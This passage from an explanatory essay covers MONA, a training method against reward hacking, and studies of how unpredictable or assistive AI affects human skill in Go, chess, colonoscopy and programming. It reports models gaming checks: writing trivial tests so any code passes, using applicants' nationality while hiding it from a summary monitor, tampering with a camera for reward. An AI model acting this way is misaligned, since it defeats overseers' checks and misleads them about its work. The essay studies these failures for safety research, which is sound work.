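Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because the agent gets no credit now for rewards it might collect later. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer can think as far ahead as they like, though they must forecast the action's effects without observing them.

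Suppose the hospital agent can prepare for next year in one of three ways, none of which has an immediate reward. The numbers are invented.

| Preparation | Overseer's forecast | Reward actually measured later |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the familiar ordering rule | 5 | 5 |
| Adopt a rule that saves money for reasons nobody can foresee | 1 | 9 |
| Reclassify shortages so that fewer are counted | 1 | 9 |

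Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the last two options equally, because it depends only on the reward measured later. MONA favours the familiar rule. The overseer does not have to recognize the reclassification as a trick, because the trick earns little as long as nobody expects it to help. But MONA also gives up a real saving of 4 units, because the unfamiliar rule has the same forecast as the trick.

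Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Other research on overseeing advanced AI tries to enlarge this area, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it. A surprising action can still earn full approval if the overseer can see why it would help. The agent may explain its idea first, although this gives it a chance to mislead the overseer.

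They formalized the claim with a diagram of what affects what in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to influence only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present judgement.

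### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same reward at each step. They differed only in whether they also credited earlier steps for later rewards.

In one environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded it for writing valid, correct tests, but not for testing the problem thoroughly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that almost any code would pass. When asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate tests that it had not written. The MONA model got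 a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests. It had also tried easy tests during training, but did not learn to prefer them because it got no reward for their effect on the next step.

In the loan environment, the model had to summarize an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, which required using nationality, but a monitor that checked the summaries found almost no mention of it.

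To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which encouraged the model to mention nationality, but the overall results stayed the same. The overseer's forecast therefore seems to have contributed little in this environment. Most of the protection came from not rewarding the summary for the later decision.

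The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that interferes with the camera can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated results from data the original researchers had released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

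That result depended on a perfect overseer, because the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, which made reward hacking more likely. In some settings, the agent still performed well without hacking even when the forecasts were very noisy. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out hacking the reward every time, so it can undo reward hacking as well as prevent it.

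A fourth environment is relevant to the problem of combined effects among many agents. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to keep prices low by taking turns winning. They could then have tested whether MONA's short-sighted training prevented this. The models tried various forms of coordination but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the experiment was inconclusive.

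### What the agent gives up

None of these results measures how much useful performance would be lost by using MONA. In the coding, loan and camera environments, the plans with the highest measured reward were ones the designers did not want, so MONA was meant to lose that reward. To measure the loss of useful performance, an experiment would also need to include good plans that the overseer could not foresee.

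Farquhar and colleagues give a historical example of such a plan. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that expert observers took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty learning this move because nobody could have forecast its value. As with Deep Blue, learning to make surprising moves was safe because the game's rules define winning exactly.

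The theory is more encouraging. If the overseer's forecasts are as good as a perfect player's, MONA finds the best policy. If the overseer can only forecast how well they would finish the task themselves, MONA still does at least as well as they would. At every step the agent picks the action that would be best if the overseer then took over, and these small improvements can add up to better performance than the overseer's. But both proofs require accurate forecasts, which are hardest to get for unfamiliar plans.

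How much the agent loses depends largely on what the overseer will approve. The strictest rule is to approve an action only if the overseer could use it to finish the task. A looser rule, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, is to approve an action if the overseer can see why it would help, even if only the agent could carry out the rest. The overseer could also rely on a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether the action will succeed. Traders might then bet on a plan because they expect it to score well, even if no one understands or endorses the reason.

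In the loosest version, the overseer waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tested an intermediate version in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model made each decision, and the result determined the approval for the summary. Nationality began to influence the decisions again.

People could drift into the same mistake informally. If several opaque ordering rules have worked well, pharmacists may start to forecast that the next one will too. They would then be approving rules based on past results, without seeing why the rules should work. The reward would still appear to be based on foresight, but it would have lost most of its protective effect.

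### Criticism and a follow-up

A commenter on *MONA*, a post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, suspected that an agent trained on a judge's approval would learn actions that looked good to the judge but accomplished nothing. The reply was that a weak agent might be inefficient, but an overseer who could see earlier steps would usually correct a mistake at the next one. That is reasonable for booking a restaurant, where a wrong click is obvious a moment later, but less reassuring for a stock rule whose flaws take six months to appear.

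Another commenter asked why the overseer should not just choose the actions. If the agent learned to propose whatever the overseer would have done, MONA would add nothing. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that performance on the true objective improved during training in both language-model environments, so the agents had learned something useful. But in the coding task, they had told the agent to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they had not told the overseer to do the same. The improvement in that task therefore does not show that an agent could surpass an overseer of equal ability.

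A reader also wanted to see MONA tested on ordinary tasks that had not been chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers agreed, but explained that multi-step training of language models had been difficult when they began and that the core team had moved on. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough. They intended it for systems whose mistakes people could no longer detect.

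Heath, an independent researcher whose paper has not been peer-reviewed, tried a more realistic overseer in the camera environment. This overseer used two simple statistical models, trained on examples, to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to reward hacking. Its approval was the probability of intended behaviour minus the probability of reward hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

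The loss may have little to do with the imperfect overseer. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack its reward, so the zero rate of reward hacking is weak evidence of safety. The overseer also needed examples that someone had already labelled as reward hacking, so this version would lack MONA's main advantage, which is that it should work when nobody can recognize reward hacking.

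### Checking an answer and approving a step

The two methods would treat the hospital's opaque ordering rule differently. In a prover-verifier game, the agent could design any rule and then argue for it. If the verifier could check the argument, the agent would earn full reward, even if nobody had thought of such a rule before. Under MONA, the pharmacists would have to understand why the rule was likely to help before anyone tried it. A surprising rule could still pass if its advantages were clear in advance, but a preparatory step like Move 37 could not, because its value appears only much later.

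However, the game requires problems with known answers, and nobody yet knows the right answers for next year's stock. Designers could train on past years and hope that the skill of writing checkable arguments carries over, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it transfers to other subjects. MONA can use the pharmacists' forecasts immediately. If those forecasts are poor, the agent will be less useful to the hospital and may have learned what pharmacists like to approve.

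Each method could make up for a weakness in the other. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about a single step. The prover-verifier game is meant to counter this by training a verifier on convincing errors. A hospital could have such a verifier examine the agent's explanation of each step before the pharmacists forecast how useful the step will be. This would also combine the methods' drawbacks, because the agent would get less reward for steps whose value nobody could foresee and for explanations that a weaker model could not follow.

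An impact penalty would complement MONA in a more basic way, by limiting how much each step can change. Approval of single steps is safe only if no single step can do unacceptable harm, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep the steps small. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent. The impact limit would give designers a way to set that size, and the overseer's approval would then cover steps that change little but make the world harder to understand.

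Small, well-understood steps can still lead to an outcome nobody intended. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the path that seems best to people at every step might end in a serious reward hack, which is close to the drift Christiano described. The pharmacists might approve a hundred changes to the ordering system, each for a good reason, and then find that no one can explain how the changes work together. MONA would have rewarded the agent for all of them, because the overseer forecasts how useful the next step will be, and a useful step can still make the whole system harder to follow.

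## Evidence from chess, Go, medicine, software and mathematics

People already use some AI systems that surprise them and others that do roughly what they expect. If a surprise penalty protects understanding, people should tend to lose their grasp of a subject when they work with unpredictable programs and keep it when the programs are predictable. Games provide the best evidence about unpredictable programs, because players have recorded their moves for decades and stronger programs can now evaluate every move. Medicine and programming provide evidence about tools that mostly do what users expect. None of this research was designed to test a surprise penalty, and most of it did not measure how well people could predict the programs.

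### Go after AlphaGo

After losing to AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol said its moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 to see how play changed afterwards. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because players seem to learn most from AI in the early stages.

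KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If a player's move leaves a 47% chance of winning and KataGo's choice would have left 50%, the move scores 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. The researchers call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier recorded game contains. Novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before the strong programs appeared, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points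 and the others by 0.60.

Players seem to have learned something that they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

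Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Their study compares professionals before and after 2016, with no group that lacked access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed. The program that scored the moves is also of the same general kind as those the players studied, so some of the rise in scores may come from players choosing moves more like its own. Even so, quality had changed little for more than six decades, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had risen just then for unrelated reasons.

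A strict surprise penalty would have kept AlphaGo close to what professionals expected, and they would have had less to learn from it. But Go players, unlike the pharmacists in the hospital example, can see from the result which side played better, replay the moves, and check any position with a strong program. The study cannot separate the effect of seeing surprising moves from the effect of being able to practice with a program at any time.

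### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether people can learn surprising ideas from a program. AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for "concepts", their term for patterns of internal activity that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected.

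Each candidate concept had to pass two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the concept from examples and use it in new positions, and the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, they solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how well the grandmasters could predict the program.

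| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Before that, the detour looks like a waste of time, and a surprise penalty based on efficiency would discourage it. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster could explain why the detour was clever.

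The evidence for learning is weaker than it first appears. The study was small and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Practice, easier puzzles or a new willingness to look for strange moves could explain some of the gain, though Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If that standard error describes the variation between concepts, it is too small, because 11 extra puzzles spread across 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32.

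*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, says that one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. It also says that grandmasters often mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

People can therefore sometimes learn from behaviour that they could not have predicted. But some of the best players in the world studied the ideas that researchers had selected as most teachable, and the players still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The study gives no indication of whether anyone could learn the ideas that the researchers filtered out. It does show that, at least in chess, it is practical to test whether people can predict decisions they have not seen, as suggested earlier for updating an observer model.

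### Chess engines built for weaker partners

Grandmasters can study a surprising move after the game, but someone who takes over a task midway needs to know what to do next. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines for this situation. Each side in their games was a strong engine paired with a weak one. In the "tag team" version, a coin flip before every move decided which engine played it, so the strong engine had to leave positions that its partner could handle. In "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose a move with it.

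The weak engine was usually Maia 1100, which imitates online players at about the 20th percentile of skill. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

The researchers tried three ways to build a compatible partner. The Tree engine looks ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions. The Expector engine uses models of the other players to choose whatever gives its team the best average chance of winning over the next move or two. The Attuned engine is a copy of Leela that the researchers retrained on games between such teams. The table gives each engine's score against Leela in ordinary chess and its team's score against Leela's team. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal opponents would each score 50%.

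| Game | Engine | Alone against Leela | With Maia against Leela and Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag team | Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Tag team | Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% |
| Tag team | Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Hand and brain | Tree | 0.5% | 60.0% |
| Hand and brain | Expector | Cannot play alone | 56.5% |
| Hand and brain | Attuned | 4.5% | 55.0% |

All the engines were much weaker than Leela on their own, but their teams won more than half the points. Weakness alone was not enough to win, since Maia scored only 7.5% when it took the strong engine's place in the tag-team games. In the tag-team games, the Expector's own moves lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more in winning chances than Leela's, while its partner's moves lost an average of 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner.

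Some of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. When the researchers changed the Expector so that it only set traps, its team scored 62.5%. When it only tried to help its own partner, the team scored 57.0%. The second figure is the better estimate of what a team gains when its stronger player is easy to follow. The Attuned engine did not measurably help its partner's next move.

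The benefits also depended on knowing the partner. When the researchers paired engines designed for Maia 1100 with Maia 1900, which imitates stronger players, three of the six scored below 50%. The Expector and Attuned teams each scored 44% with a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish, which played about as well as Maia 1100 but in a very different style. The Expector did better with models of 23 individual human players. Using only a generic model of someone at a similar level, it had a median score of 53.3% and was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. A surprise penalty with the wrong observer model could likewise make an agent less capable without making it easier to work with.

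These results suggest that the effect of compatibility on performance depends on how much the partner does. Compatibility made the engines far weaker alone, but it improved the team's results because the partner made many of the moves. Similarly, if pharmacists had to take over ordering every weekend, a familiar rule might produce better results than an opaque one. If the agent always placed the orders itself, the familiar rule would only make the results worse.

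The weak partners in these experiments were also programs. Maia cannot learn from its partner or become confused over time, so the study shows only that Maia could continue the game successfully, not that a person would understand the position.

### Polyp detection with and without AI

The detection programs used in colonoscopy are much less surprising than AlphaZero. They mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and the endoscopist can look at the marked tissue and decide whether to act. If people can lose skill while using a tool like this, predictable behaviour is not enough to preserve its users' skill.

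Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the program was used. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI during the three months before the program's introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

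The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the program was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that endoscopists who came to rely on the program became less attentive without it.

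Other explanations are possible because the comparison was not randomized. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, so they could not check whether the endoscopists were hurrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients may have affected the results.

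Even with the program switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either reliance on AI had weakened their performance even while the program was helping them, or something else lowered detection in both groups. If something else did, the fall in the unaided rate is weaker evidence of a loss of skill.

The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists, who started with a detection rate of 37.5%, account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average by chance, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy.

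A longer study found no such decline in unaided detection after an AI program was introduced. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial about the study, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved even without AI, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. The study had weaknesses, since it covered a single centre, did not identify beginners as a separate group and included developers of the program among the researchers. The editorial attributes the decline in Poland mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

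Other results are mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI methods for detecting the disease early, mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with AI performed better on their own. With so few people, individual talent could easily explain the difference.

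The Polish study therefore shows that users' skill may decline even when a tool does what they expect, but not that such a decline is usual. If the decline was real, a surprise penalty could hardly have prevented it, because the likely cause was that endoscopists were searching less carefully. They might even rely more on a dependable program than on an erratic one.

### Learning to program with an assistant

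In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic studied how people acquire a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The participants had to complete two short tasks with the library. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks, and the rest worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used.

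Participants with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67% (p = 0.01). The difference was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups probably did not differ much in ability beforehand, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies.

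How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain the code or answer conceptual questions did much better on the quiz than those who let it do the work. But participants chose their own approach, and programmers who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

The assistant did what people asked, and the code worked. A penalty on surprising code would have given it little reason to behave differently, since participants who had never seen the library had few expectations about the code. The participants learned less because they did less of the thinking. An agent trained to leave people able to pass such a quiz would have had a reason to explain the code or leave part of the task to them.

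Participants took the quiz right after a short session with one library, so the experiment does not show how much people would know after a year of work. It also measured what people failed to learn, whereas the colonoscopy studies tested for the loss of a skill people already had. Both matter for a surprise penalty, because programmers who never learn a system will have few expectations for the penalty to protect.

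### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", which colleagues can examine before accepting. This lets people evaluate an agent's work even if they could not have predicted it, but only if they have time to review it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes recent research on how people review pull requests from AI agents. Duma and colleagues found that many of these pull requests receive no review. Automated agents do a substantial part of the reviews that do happen, and people often direct the agent that wrote the code without examining the code themselves. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

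The extra rounds could mean that AI-written code is harder to evaluate or contains more mistakes, or that reviewers ask for more changes because an agent makes them quickly and without objecting. The agents may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. A count of rounds cannot distinguish these explanations, and it excludes code that nobody discussed. The finding is compatible with the fall in comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues reported, since reviewers can go back and forth more often while saying less about each line.

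*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is a long-term study of a company with a "2x" AI mandate. Its title identifies the volume of code as the problem. The mandate makes the results harder to interpret, because pressure to produce more can lead people to submit less careful work and approve it faster, whatever tools they use. Results from one company also may not apply to those that adopt AI more slowly.

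Suppose a team can properly review at most 100 human-written changes a week, and AI then doubles the number of changes and writes all of them. If each AI-written change takes 11.8% more rounds of review and every round takes the same time, the team needs 2.24 times as many hours. Without extra hours, it can review only 45% of the changes as carefully as before.

A surprise penalty on individual changes would not prevent this, because each change might be simple and expected. A penalty on changes that people could not evaluate in a day would not prevent it either, because reviewers who receive forty changes a day cannot spend a day on each. Designers would have to measure what people can evaluate in the time they actually have, given all their other work.

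### Mathematics manuscripts and formal proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported that the collection includes a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

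Formal proofs are close to ideally checkable. Lean's checker is a small program that could never have discovered the proofs, but it can reject any step that does not follow from the axioms and earlier results, however unexpected or unnatural the argument is. Unlike the smallest verifiers in the prover-verifier game, it can check the work of a far more capable prover, because a formal proof spells out every step. This also makes such proofs long and tedious for people to read. If the checker works correctly and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, a mathematician can rely on the conclusion without trusting the model.

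However, the proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. For example, Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the author chooses another type of number. A statement that is false on paper can therefore be true in Lean. A missing condition or a badly chosen definition can also make a difficult theorem trivial. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the two versions, although this usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

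A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or help people see why it is true. If a specialist needed 40 hours to study each manuscript, all 722 would take about 28,900 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Mathematicians could use the verified results long before anyone understood most of them. The grandmasters' experience suggests that people can learn from such work, but somebody has to select the teachable ideas and present them well.

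As with Deep Blue's moves, a strict surprise penalty would probably have ruled out many of these proofs. A penalty on work that people cannot check would have permitted those with valid formal versions. The model could also look for a proof in its own way and translate it into Lean afterwards, which might avoid much of the legibility tax.

Few other subjects have such an exact way of checking answers. A hospital could use Lean to prove that an ordering program never lets the stock of a drug fall below 20 boxes if demand stays within a stated range. Pharmacists would still have to judge whether 20 boxes are enough and whether the range is realistic. Where no formal check exists, overseers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model became harder to monitor.
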